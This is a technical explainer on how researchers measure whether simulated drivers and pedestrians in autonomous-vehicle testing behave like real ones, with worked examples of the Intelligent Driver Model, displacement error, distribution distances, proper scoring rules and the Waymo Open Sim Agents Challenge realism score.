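# Realism metrics for simulated road users: testing whether simulated drivers and pedestrians behave like real ones

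## What simulated road users are and what it means for them to be realistic

Developers of autonomous vehicles do much of their testing in simulation, where computer models control the motion of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians that the driving software encounters. If these simulated road users don't behave like real ones, whether the software crashes in simulation is weak evidence of whether it would crash on a street. Researchers use realism metrics to measure how closely simulated road users behave like real ones.

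Suppose a human drove a sensor-equipped car towards a junction to make an unprotected left turn, a turn across oncoming traffic with no green arrow to hold it back. The car was travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), with another car 20 m behind at the same speed. The driver kept that speed almost to the junction, braked late and turned just ahead of an oncoming car. The sensors recorded everyone's position and heading several times a second, producing the *log*. A developer wants to know how a new *planner*, the software that decides how an autonomous vehicle moves, would handle the same junction. The simulation starts from a moment in the log and gives the planner control of the car that made the recording, which becomes the *ego vehicle*. Any other road user whose motion comes from a model is a *simulated agent*. A *rollout* is one simulated future from that starting moment, and a simulator usually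 generates many because people could have acted in several ways.

The planner is more cautious than the human and slows to 5 m/s well before the junction to let the oncoming car pass. In a *closed-loop* simulation, each step depends on what every road user did in earlier steps, so the driver behind can brake in response. An *open-loop* simulation generates the whole future at once from the starting scene, so the ego vehicle's later actions cannot change it.

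*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public competition for simulated agents, run by the autonomous-driving company Waymo. The rules admit only closed-loop entries, in which the model must take in the updated scene before moving any agent, ten times per simulated second for eight seconds. One high-ranking 2023 entry, MTR+++, was less clearly closed-loop because it replanned only every two seconds, in which time a car at 10 m/s travels 20 m.

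### Replay, a formula, or a learned model

Simulators mainly move the other road users by replaying recorded paths, applying a car-following formula, or running a model trained on human driving. *Driving is a Game* (2025), a paper on planning, uses all three side by side.

*Log replay* moves everyone exactly as recorded, whatever the ego vehicle does. It is perfectly faithful as long as the planner drives just as the human did. But in the left turn the planner has slowed to 5 m/s, while the replayed car behind is still doing 10 m/s. That car closes the 20 m gap in four seconds and hits the back of the ego vehicle, although the real driver never had a slow car in front. Montali and colleagues call the growing difference between the logged and the simulated ego vehicle "pose divergence". They note that replay in this situation makes real drivers look far more aggressive than they are.

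The effect can be large. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, ran four planners in reconstructed street scenes and found that 39 to 47% of episodes under log replay ended in a collision. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault, and nearly all of the not-at-fault ones were rear-end collisions like the one above. When the same recorded cars could brake for an obstruction, the number of episodes with a not-at-fault collision fell from 195 to 9 out of 656. Li and colleagues did not test whether those cars brake as real drivers would. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that replayed traffic hit the ego vehicle in 83.46% of scenarios, but they selected those scenarios so that somebody would have to react. Replay is therefore useless for such cases, but the figure is not an estimate of how often they occur.

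The usual remedy is the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the gap to the car ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. In the simplified form they use,

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

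Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, $s$ the bumper-to-bumper gap and $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing. The driver's desired gap, $s^*$, is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, a distance that grows with speed (set by the time headway $T$), and an extra distance when the car is closing in on the one ahead. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate. The term in $v/v_0$ keeps the car at its desired speed on an empty road, and the term in $s^*/s$ slows it when the actual gap is too small.

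Take the car behind the ego vehicle, with $v = 10$ m/s, $s = 20$ m and $\Delta v = 5$ m/s. Treiber and colleagues used $a = 0.73$ m/s², $b = 1.67$ m/s² and $T = 1.6$ s; let $s_0$ be 2 m and, for a town street, $v_0$ be 15 m/s. The desired gap is then

$$s^* = 2 + 16 + \frac{10 \times 5}{2\sqrt{0.73 \times 1.67}} \approx 40.6 \text{ m},$$

about twice the real one, and the acceleration is

$$\dot v = 0.73\,[\,1 - 0.198 - 4.13\,] \approx -2.4 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

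The car brakes somewhat harder than the formula's comfortable rate and avoids the collision. If the ego vehicle had kept to 10 m/s, $\Delta v$ would have been zero, $s^*$ would have been 18 m, and the acceleration would have been within a hundredth of zero, so the follower would have held its speed, as the human in the log did.

The formula covers only a single lane and a car's response to the vehicle ahead. Treiber and colleagues restricted themselves to traffic in which lane changes do not matter, and built the model so that it never crashes. Planner tests now use it at junctions. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark built from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. In nuPlan, IDM cars follow the centre line of their lane and the formula controls their speed. The benchmark replays pedestrians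 and cyclists from the log because its designers judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model, so even in a nominally reactive test, a pedestrian walks the recorded path whatever the ego vehicle does.

Montali and colleagues describe IDM agents as "overly accommodating". The car behind gives way however abruptly the ego vehicle pulls in and brakes, and its simulated driver is never distracted or irritated. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) adds that these agents cannot react to vehicles in the next lane, and that such passive traffic can hide a planner's faults. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) criticises IDM cars for being uncooperative at junctions. Both criticisms are right, because an IDM car yields to anything directly ahead of it and to nothing else. The oncoming car in the left turn would therefore never slow down to let the ego vehicle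 across. *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the formula is also deterministic. With fixed settings, the same scene always produces the same response, whereas human drivers would vary in how they brake.

*Learned agents* take their behaviour from recorded traffic instead of from a rule. In the simplest version, called behaviour cloning, a neural network receives the map and the recent motion of everyone nearby, and is trained to choose actions like those of the recorded drivers. Two designs are prominent. Next-token models work much as language models do. SMART, one of the traffic agents in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), repeatedly predicts every road user's next movement from a fixed vocabulary of half-second movements. Diffusion models start with random noise in place of future paths and remove it step by step until plausible motion remains.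 Both kinds can generate a different future each time, so the car behind the ego vehicle may brake early in one rollout and late in another.

Small errors by a learned agent carry a rollout into situations unlike the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger. A planner under test pushes the rollout there faster. In the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) call this the causality gap: the models learn by passively observing what drivers did, but developers use them to find out what drivers would do if the ego vehicle acted differently. A network could learn from the log that the car behind usually matches the ego vehicle's speed without learning that it brakes *because* the ego vehicle brakes.

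### Three things "realistic" can mean

Rahmani and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed working definition of realistic simulation, and they distinguish several aims that researchers tend to treat as one.

The most common meaning of realism is statistical fidelity, which requires that, over many scenes, simulated traffic show the same mix of speeds, gaps, turns and near misses as recorded traffic. Montali and colleagues define realistic agents as those that match the distribution of scenarios in real driving, and the Waymo realism score, which ranks the entries in their challenge, measures this. The great practical advantage of statistical fidelity is that recorded traffic provides a right answer, so anyone with a log can compare rollouts against it.

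Counterfactual validity is the most important aim for the left turn. It means that simulated road users respond plausibly to something the ego vehicle never did in the recording. No log contains the right response, because nobody recorded what the driver behind would have done about a car slowing to 5 m/s at that spot, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues force the ego vehicle off its recorded course and count collisions, departures from the road and physically impossible manoeuvres. This test can expose a bad response, but an agent can pass it without behaving like a real driver. *ReactDrive* (2026), which generates video of traffic reacting to a chosen ego manoeuvre, used human judges instead. They saw pairs of clips with the same history and the same ego action, without knowing which system had made which, and preferred ReactDrive's agents for reactivity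 in 96.0% of comparisons. This result shows that its agents look better than the rival systems' agents, but it doesn't measure how close they come to real drivers.

Simulated traffic can have either of these properties without the other. Log replay reproduces the recorded motion of the surrounding traffic exactly, but the replayed cars don't respond to the ego vehicle and can rear-end it. IDM cars respond to the car ahead, but their behavior doesn't match the statistics of real traffic. Peng and colleagues compared times to collision (the seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed) in simulated and recorded traffic, using a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions coincide. IDM traffic scored 0.0615 and their own diffusion agents 0.0149. The ego collision rate was also higher with IDM cars (2.33%) than with replayed ones (1.53%), which they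 attributed to late reactions in complicated scenes. Their planner evidently had far less trouble with replayed traffic than the planners Li and colleagues tested, so the harm replay does must depend heavily on the planner and the scenes.

The last aim is to reproduce the mental process behind human driving, including limited attention, delayed reactions and misjudged risk. Rahmani and colleagues argue that models built this way could generate human errors in a principled way and could carry over to situations missing from the data, such as streets with many autonomous vehicles. However, detailed cognitive models need hand-written rules and have mostly run in simplified settings. Trajectories alone can be evidence against a proposed mental process but cannot confirm it, since quite different processes may produce the same path. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach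 to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, propose comparing a driver model with natural driving at two levels, the tactical choice of manoeuvre and the operational control of speed and steering used to carry it out. They tested a model that explains driving as the pursuit of a learned reward, and its operational behaviour did not match that of human drivers.

Counterfactual validity matters most for testing a planner, because any planner worth testing will eventually leave the recorded path. Most published scores measure statistical fidelity, which is relevant because agents that cannot reproduce ordinary traffic are unlikely to respond well to unusual traffic. But statistical fidelity does not establish counterfactual validity without further argument.

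### Distance from the log, and the collision rate

Two simple measures suggest themselves to anyone who has to score simulated agents, and both go wrong even for statistical fidelity.

*Average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance between where an agent was in the rollout and where the log has it at the same moment:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t - y_t\rVert,$$

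with $\hat y_t$ the simulated position, $y_t$ the recorded one and $T$ now the number of time steps. Suppose the oncoming car in the log held 10 m/s for eight seconds. In one rollout its driver eases off to 8 m/s, a courteous and entirely ordinary thing to do near a junction. Ignoring the moment it takes to slow down, the simulated car falls 2 m further behind its recorded position every second, and at ten steps per second its ADE is 8.1 m. In another rollout the car keeps exactly the recorded speed but runs 2 m to the left of the recorded path, straddling the centre line where the ego vehicle is waiting to turn. Its ADE is 2 m. By this measure the dangerous driver is four times as good as the polite one.

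Averaging over many scenes does not solve the problem either. Suppose that, five seconds in, half of all drivers would be stopped at the line and half would be 30 m beyond it. An agent parked 15 m beyond the line, in the middle of the junction, has an expected error of 15 m. An agent that behaves like the humans, stopping half the time and going half the time, has the same expected error.

In the 2023 Waymo challenge, for example, MTR+++ stayed closer to the log than MVTE, a variant of the winning entry, with an ADE of 2.13 m against 3.86 m, yet MVTE had the higher realism score. MVTE drew its rollouts from a pool of models to make them more varied, which increases their average distance from the log whenever people could reasonably have done several things. A common fix is to count only the rollout closest to the log. Montali and colleagues found that entries which did well on this minimum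 tended to have better realism scores, whereas plain ADE showed no such trend. But the minimum ignores the other rollouts, and a developer will run the planner against those as well. *Beyond RMSE* (2022) found a similar problem with root-mean-square error, a close relative of ADE. It tested three learned models on highway merging, and it was hard to tell from the error alone in what ways a model's behaviour was human-like.

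The *collision rate*, the share of simulated episodes that contain a collision, at least measures something people care about. But Montali and colleagues point out that agents can easily bring it to zero by never moving. If all the simulated road users in the left-turn example froze, the oncoming car would stop in the road, the car behind would stay 20 m back, and the ego vehicle would turn safely, even though real traffic doesn't behave this way.

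Several teams in the 2023 challenge searched for collision-free futures or discarded rollouts that contained a crash. Real traffic includes distracted drivers and close calls, which should cause trouble for a poor planner, so removing every collision defeats part of the test's purpose. Peng and colleagues found collisions between surrounding vehicles at a rate of 0.17% in IDM traffic, 0.40% in replayed traffic and 0.44% with their learned agents. If a lower rate were always better, IDM traffic would rank first, although it was less realistic by their other measures. The recorded rate is a more sensible target, but some of the 0.40% probably comes from labelling errors that make recorded vehicle outlines overlap, since real cars seldom collide that often.

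## Choosing how to compare simulated behaviour with recorded behaviour

Statistical fidelity concerns the whole range of behaviour, so measuring it means comparing distributions. Displacement error compares only one rollout with one recording, and the collision rate counts only one kind of event. To compare distributions, a tester has to decide which features of the traffic to measure, whether to combine all the scenes or keep them separate, and how to express the difference between the distributions as a number.

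### Which features to measure

Eight seconds of traffic with 30 road users, at ten steps per second, contain 2,400 positions and headings. That is too much to compare as a whole, so testers reduce it to features, which are single quantities such as speed. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) uses features that describe a vehicle's own motion (speed and acceleration) and its relation to other vehicles (distance to the one ahead) and to the road (distance from the lane's centre line). The nine features in the Waymo realism score cover the same three categories.

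A feature can only reveal faults that affect it. Speed, for instance, reveals little about which way cars turn. *Symphony* (2022), an early learned simulator, measured the curvature of the lane each vehicle took wherever the road branched, to check whether simulated vehicles turned left, turned right and went straight as often as human drivers do. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, which introduced the simulator NeuralNDE in 2023, measured how far away the conflicting vehicle was and how fast it was going when a driver yielded at a roundabout. For the left turn, a yielding feature like this is more useful than another measure of speed.

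Some features also differ for reasons unrelated to behaviour. *CtRL-Sim* (2024) measured the distance between simulated and recorded distributions, with zero meaning they were identical. One baseline, which replayed recorded driving through the simulator's physics, scored 0.001 for speed but 0.174 for acceleration, about the same as a learned imitation model (0.169). Acceleration is calculated from differences between successive speeds, which magnify small errors. Testers who run a replay baseline first can tell how much of a gap comes from the simulator's physics.

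### Pooling all the scenes or comparing them one by one

The simplest procedure is to put every simulated speed from every scene into one histogram and every recorded speed into another, then compare the two. *BITS* (2022) did this for speed and for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This dataset-level comparison doesn't require matching simulated vehicles with recorded ones, and a large dataset gives smooth histograms.

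Pooling speeds from all scenes into one histogram discards the circumstances in which each speed occurred. Suppose every car in a dataset starts at 7.5 m/s. In half the scenes, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing and human drivers slow to 5 m/s. In the other half, the road ahead clears and they speed up to 10 m/s. A faulty simulator does the reverse, speeding up at the pedestrian and slowing on the clear road. Both pools then have half their final speeds at 5 m/s and half at 10 m/s, so the histograms match and any distance between them is zero. Adding acceleration as a feature doesn't help, because both pools contain the same mix of braking and speeding up.

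A scene-level comparison keeps each recording together with the rollouts that start from the same moment. The tester fits a probability density to the simulated values from that scene and reads off its height at the value in the log. With $K$ simulated values $x_1,\dots,x_K$ and a logged value $y$, a common choice is the kernel density estimate,

$$\hat f(y)=\frac{1}{Kh}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varphi\!\left(\frac{y-x_k}{h}\right),\qquad \varphi(u)=\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

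which places a small bell curve of width $h$ on each simulated value and averages the curves. Take a crossing scene in which the recorded driver slowed to 5 m/s, and let $h$ be 1 m/s. If four rollouts from a good simulator end at 4, 5, 5 and 6 m/s, the likelihood of the logged speed is

$$\hat f(5)=\frac{0.242+0.399+0.399+0.242}{4}\approx 0.32.$$

If the faulty simulator's rollouts end at 9, 10, 10 and 11 m/s, the likelihood is about 0.00003, more than 9,000 times lower. The clear-road scenes give the same two figures, so the fault still shows after averaging over scenes.

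Montali and colleagues chose likelihoods of this kind for the Waymo challenge, with histograms of 32 rollouts in place of bell curves. They report that dataset-level distances like those in *BITS* showed "limited sensitivity" in their experiments. They give a reason when discussing the Fréchet inception distance, a standard score for image generators. It condenses a whole test set into one mean and one covariance, so a single example hardly affects it. On one of the two datasets in *BITS*, for example, a rival model called SocialGAN matched the recorded speeds better than BITS did (1.48 against 1.96, where lower is better). Yet 19.45% of SocialGAN's vehicles left the road, compared with 0.46% for BITS and 0.84% in the recordings.

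Pooling is still a good way to find a bias across the whole simulation. *Symphony* repeatedly discarded the rollouts that a trained classifier rated least realistic. On Waymo's own data, this cut the share of scenes with a collision from 16.65% to 1.84%, and the error of the closest rollout fell slightly. But the pooled curvature distance nearly doubled, and the histograms showed that the simulated cars were now making too few right turns.

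Pooled comparisons can also keep some of the context. NeuralNDE's yielding features, for example, include only moments when somebody yields. Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, use a neural network to find the recorded scenes most similar to each stretch of simulation, and compare it with those alone. They designed this for long simulations, in which vehicles enter and leave until those present have no recorded counterparts. They argue that comparison with the entire dataset gives trivial driving policies misleadingly high scores, and makes fast traffic look wrong because most recorded traffic is slow. Their method correlated better with the standard short-simulation scores than the dataset-wide method did (0.83 against 0.74), which is useful evidence if the standard scores are sound.

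Scene-level scores usually involve some pooling too. *SceneDiffuser* (2024) states that the Waymo score pools each road user's values over all time steps as well as all rollouts. Montali and colleagues did this so that agents need not repeat a recorded behaviour at exactly the recorded moment. However, it creates a smaller version of the pedestrian problem, since a driver who slows down and then speeds up can have the same pooled speeds as one who does the reverse.

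### One recorded future for each scene

Suppose that 70% of oncoming drivers would keep going and 30% would slow down to let the ego vehicle turn. A simulator can produce thousands of futures from that moment, but the log contains only one because the situation happened once. We therefore can't compare the simulated distribution with a recorded one for that scene.

The diversity score in *BITS* measures how much rollouts from the same starting scene differ. BITS scored 22.94 on one dataset, while the recordings scored 0.00 because each recorded scene has only one version. The paper counts more diversity as better, but the recordings cannot show how much diversity would be realistic.

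Likelihood gets round the problem by averaging over many scenes. Let $q$ be the probability that a simulator gives to the oncoming driver keeping going. Over many similar scenes, its average log-likelihood is

$$0.7\ln q+0.3\ln(1-q).$$

The average score is −0.611 for the correct value, $q=0.7$. It falls to −0.765 for an overconfident simulator with $q=0.9$ and to −0.693 for one with $q=0.5$. A score is called *strictly proper* if the true distribution scores better on average than any other. A single scene is weak evidence of which simulator is right, because $q=0.9$ scores better than $q=0.7$ whenever the recorded driver kept going.

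The logarithm is essential here because averaging the probabilities themselves would favour the wrong simulator. The correct simulator would score $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$, and one whose drivers never eased off would score 0.70. The Waymo realism score averages likelihoods, not their logarithms, across scenes, so it lacks the guarantee that strict propriety provides.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, worked out what happens when developers tune a simulator using displacement errors instead. If they minimise the squared error averaged over runs, its expected value is

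$$\lVert\mu_{\text{sim}}-\mu_{\text{real}}\rVert^2+\text{simulated variance}+\text{real variance},$$

where $\mu$ denotes the mean path. The easiest way to reduce this is to remove the simulated variance, so every simulated driver ends up behaving alike. If they minimise the error of the average path, the amount of variation makes no difference at all. If they keep only the closest run, the best amount of variation changes with the number of runs. In a simple case with one normally distributed quantity and very many runs, the winning simulator has drivers who vary 1.73 times as much as real ones.

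Many simulators can generate paths but cannot report how probable a path is. For these, Zhou and colleagues recommend the energy score, which is strictly proper and needs no fitted density:

$$\text{ES}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent simulated values, and a lower score is better. The second term offsets the penalty for variation. In the crossing scene, the good simulator's speeds differ on average by 0.5 m/s from the logged 5 m/s and by 1 m/s from one another, so its score is $0.5-0.5=0$. The faulty simulator scores $5-0.5=4.5$. Zhou and colleagues tried the method on repeated drives by 11 drivers, which, unlike ordinary traffic logs, include several recorded futures for much the same situation. Among the simulation-based methods they tried, the energy score gave the best predictions of drives not used for tuning, but the predicted range of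 behaviour was still too narrow.

A simulator can improve on pooled measures while getting worse on scene-level ones. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) added a method called CRAFT to an existing simulator, CAT-K. CRAFT steers agents away from moves that a second network rates as abnormal. The pooled speed distance improved from 0.0102 to 0.0092, and the share of scenes with a collision fell from 15.7% to 10.8%, compared with 5.2% in the recordings. But the scene-level Waymo realism score dropped from 0.765 to 0.719.

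Wang and colleagues blame the logs, which often don't record why a driver acted as they did. In one scene, a recorded car slowed, probably for something the sensors could not see, and then disappeared from the log. CAT-K's simulated car copied the slowing and stopped in the middle of an empty road, while CRAFT's drove on. CAT-K scored 0.6120 and CRAFT scored 0.5103.

This explanation is plausible for that scene, but the reported displacement errors suggest another cause for the overall drop. CAT-K's rollouts were 3.88 m from the log on average, and the closest was 1.99 m away. CRAFT's rollouts were 3.55 m away on average, and the closest was 3.34 m away. Since the closest of CRAFT's 32 rollouts was barely closer than the average, its rollouts were probably almost identical. A scene-level likelihood falls when the simulator produces only one future for a scene where people might have chosen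 several. This can be hidden in a pooled histogram, because speeds still vary between scenes.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

A tester who pools the data needs a measure of how much the recorded and simulated histograms differ. Suppose half the recorded cars travel at 0–5 m/s, half at 5–10 m/s and none at 10–15 m/s, so the recorded shares are $p=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$. In the simulation, a quarter of the cars travel at 10–15 m/s instead of 5–10 m/s, so the simulated shares are $q=(0.5,\,0.25,\,0.25)$.

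The *Jensen-Shannon distance* compares each histogram with their average, $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\sqrt{\frac{D(p\,\|\,m)+D(q\,\|\,m)}{2}},\qquad D(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Applied directly to $q$ and $p$, it would be infinite here because some simulated cars fall where no recorded car does. Comparing each distribution with their average, $m$, avoids this. In the example, $m=(0.5,\,0.375,\,0.125)$ and the two divergences are 0.144 and 0.072. The distance is the square root of their mean, $\sqrt{0.108}\approx0.33$, and the largest possible distance is 0.83.

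The *Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of the shares and runs from 0 to 1:

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}}=\sqrt{1-(0.5+0.354)}\approx0.38.$$

NeuralNDE used the Hellinger distance in 2023, and it remains in use. *REARL* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to correct simulated highway traffic as it drifted from the recordings, and reduced the Hellinger distance for speed to 0.3067. That improves on the paper's baselines but isn't far below the 0.38 in this example, where a quarter of the cars are in the wrong speed band.

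Neither distance depends on how wrong the speeds are. If the quarter of cars that are too fast were travelling at 25–30 m/s instead of 10–15 m/s, both results would be the same. The *Wasserstein distance* takes this into account by measuring the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other. For a single feature it equals the area between the cumulative distributions $F_p$ and $F_q$, which give the share of cars at or below each speed:

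$$W(p,q)=\int|F_p(x)-F_q(x)|\,dx.$$

In the original example, a quarter of the cars must move down by one 5 m/s band, so $W=0.25\times5=1.25$ m/s. With the much faster cars, $W=0.25\times20=5$ m/s. $W$ has the same units as the feature, which makes it easier to interpret, although some papers rescale it.

Published figures are comparable only if the papers computed them the same way. Some papers report the Jensen-Shannon *divergence*, which is the square of the distance. *CtRL-Sim* takes the square root so that values are not too close to zero, while *Scenario Dreamer* (2025) reports the divergence and multiplies it by 10 or 100 for readability. CAT-K's speed distance of 0.0102 would be a divergence of about 0.0001. The figures also depend on the width of the histogram bins. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, *Scenario Dreamer* uses 1 m bins and *CtRL-Sim* uses 0.2 m bins. With one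 bin from 0 to 15 m/s, the example above would show no difference.

The reference distribution also has to come from people. *RIFT* (2025) ran its tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, without human recordings to match, so it measured the Wasserstein distance between its agents' speeds and CARLA's preset target speeds. A small distance means that the agents keep to the preset speeds. The paper also tested whether speeds and accelerations followed a normal distribution. This is a poor guide to realism, because traffic at a junction includes both stopped and moving cars, so its speeds would not be normally distributed.

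All these distances handle one feature at a time. To compare whole patterns of movement, *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) used a trained motion-forecasting network to convert each pattern into a list of numbers, then compared 33,398 recorded highway trajectories with simulated ones. One of its measures was the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity within each collection with the average similarity between the two. On every measure, its learned agents were closer to the recordings than Intelligent Driver Model cars were. However, the comparison used the centres of clusters of similar behaviour instead of every trajectory, so it could miss differences in how much drivers within a cluster vary.

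### Statistical tests and classifiers

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0.25 in the speed example. With 20 independent cars in each set, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 0.43, so the simulator would pass, but with 1,000 in each, the threshold drops to about 0.06 and it would fail. Counting every time step as a separate measurement makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because successive speeds of one car are not independent.

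*To Lane or Not to Lane?* (2020) applied this test to real and simulated travel times along one route, together with a t-test, which compares only the averages. Each test rejected the simulator in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not the same three. In one case the averages did not differ significantly ($p=0.637$) but the distributions did ($p=0.003$). The paper mistakenly treats the p-value as an indication of how closely the simulation matches reality, although the p-value also depends on the number of measurements.

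Another approach is to train a classifier to tell simulated scenes from real ones. Its success is usually reported as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a random simulated scene as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained a classifier on nine traffic features from 800 generated and 800 recorded scenes, and reported an AUC of 0.993. Every vehicle was moving in the typical generated scene, but only half were moving in the typical recorded one. The paper used this result to show that its training scenes had not been chosen to resemble the test traffic, though the same result would be a clear failure for a simulator meant to be realistic.

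A classifier can examine several features together. Given both a car's speed and whether a pedestrian is present, it could catch the faulty simulator that passed the pooled comparison. But an AUC near 0.5 may only mean that the classifier is weak or lacks the relevant features. An independent check also needs a classifier that wasn't used to train the agents. *DecompGAIL* (2025) trains its agents with a classifier whose scores stay near 0.5 in successful rollouts, but the agents learned to produce that result.

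People can also do the classifying. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) asked 21 people to tell videos of real highway merging from simulated ones, and they were right 55.71% of the time. This suggests the merges had no obvious visual faults, but viewers may not notice gaps that are slightly too short or braking that is slightly too late.

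The best comparison depends on what the tester wants to find out:

| Purpose | Suitable comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check the overall mix of speeds, gaps or turns | Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger distance on pooled data | Ignores context and depends on bin width |
| Find out how large an error is in physical units | Wasserstein distance on pooled data | Ignores context |
| Check that agents behave suitably in each situation | Log-likelihood by scene, averaged over many scenes | Needs many rollouts and a fitted density |
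| Tune a simulator that cannot report probabilities | Energy score | Less sensitive to the order of events |
| Score long simulations in which vehicles come and go | Distance to similar recorded scenes | Depends on how the tester defines "similar" |
| Judge whether a difference could be due to chance | Two-sample test | Does not measure the size of the difference |
| Look for faults nobody thought to measure | Newly trained classifier | A weak classifier passes poor simulators |

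## Computing the Waymo realism score step by step

The evaluation program of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge gathers the simulated values of a feature, such as speed, for each road user it scores in a scene. It then calculates how probable the logged values are, given the simulated ones. It does this for ten features and takes a weighted average of the results. This average is the Waymo realism score, and higher is better. A single score that combines several others in this way is called a *meta-metric*.

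Each step is simple enough to do by hand, but published descriptions contradict one another about how the evaluator treats time, how heavily it weights collisions and what it divides the total by. Waymo has also revised the calculation three times since the challenge opened in 2023, so two papers can report a "Waymo realism score" calculated in different ways.

### What entrants submit

The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. Each lasts 9.1 seconds, with ten positions per second for every road user. The first 11 positions are the history, which the model is given, and the other 80 are the eight seconds it has to simulate. Some descriptions give the history as 1 second and others as 1.1, because 11 positions at intervals of 0.1 seconds span one second. Montali and colleagues scored 44,520 test scenes, whose futures Waymo does not publish.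 Developers can compute a score without entering Waymo's challenge by using the 43,696 validation scenes.

For every scene, an entrant submits 32 rollouts. Each must include every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian that the sensors were tracking at the end of the history, up to 128 in total. The entrant gives three coordinates and a heading for each one at each step, so a scene with 128 road users requires about 1.3 million numbers. Each road user keeps the size it had at the last step of the history. The evaluator ignores road users that appear later, because the entrant could not have known about them.

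The entrant, not an outside planner, simulates the ego vehicle, using a model separate from the one that moves everybody else. The evaluator scores the ego vehicle like any other road user. Some simulated road users aren't scored, and Montali and colleagues mention that one 2023 entry moved these "non-evaluated" agents at constant velocity.

Waymo receives finished trajectories and never runs the entrant's software, so the evaluator cannot tell whether a simulation was closed-loop. Under the 2024 rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, staff check this by reading the code and the accompanying paper and by talking to the entrants. Those rules also let a model make decisions as rarely as once a second and interpolate the steps between, whereas the 2023 rules required ten decisions a second.

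### The ten features

Montali and colleagues defined nine features in 2023. The 2025 rules, also titled *Sim Agents*, added a tenth, for running red lights. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, the 2025 paper that introduced the agent model SMART-R1, lists the 2025 weights. The 2023 weights below are the ones that reproduce the scores published that year.

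| Feature | What the evaluator measures | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear speed | Distance moved per second | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear acceleration | Change in speed per second, negative when slowing | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Angular speed | Change in heading per second | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Angular acceleration | Change in angular speed per second | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Distance to nearest object | Gap to the closest other road user, negative if they overlap | 0.09 | 0.10 |
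| Collision | Whether the road user overlapped another at any step | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Time to collision | Seconds until it would hit the road user it is following, at constant speeds | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Distance to road edge | Distance to the edge of the drivable area, negative on the road | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Off-road | Whether it left the drivable area at any step | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Red-light violation | Whether a vehicle passed a red light | none | 0.05 |

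The four motion features come from differences between successive steps. A car that moves 1 m in one step has a speed of 10 m/s, and if it moves 0.98 m in the next it is slowing at 2 m/s². Speed has no sign, so reversing at 2 m/s looks the same as driving forwards at 2 m/s. Montali and colleagues accepted this because drivers seldom reverse. The evaluator measures changes in heading the shorter way round the circle, so turning from 359° to 1° counts as 2°. Montali and colleagues describe angular speed as signed, but their formula gives only the size of the turn. The 2025 rules specify a signed difference, which separates left turns from right turns.

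Montali and colleagues calculate time to collision only between an agent and the road user it is following, which the evaluator identifies from their headings and the sideways offset between them. In the left turn, the car behind the slowing ego vehicle has a time to collision of four seconds. The oncoming car isn't following the ego vehicle, so the danger between those two doesn't affect this feature, although it does affect the distance to the nearest object. Since 2025 the evaluator has calculated time to collision only for vehicles, not for pedestrians or cyclists.

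The 2025 rules describe the distance to the nearest object as the distance of other agents from the ego vehicle. Montali and colleagues instead measure it from each road user to the closest other road user, and the SMART-R1 paper gives the same definition as theirs for 2025. Measuring only from the ego vehicle would miss two pedestrians walking into each other.

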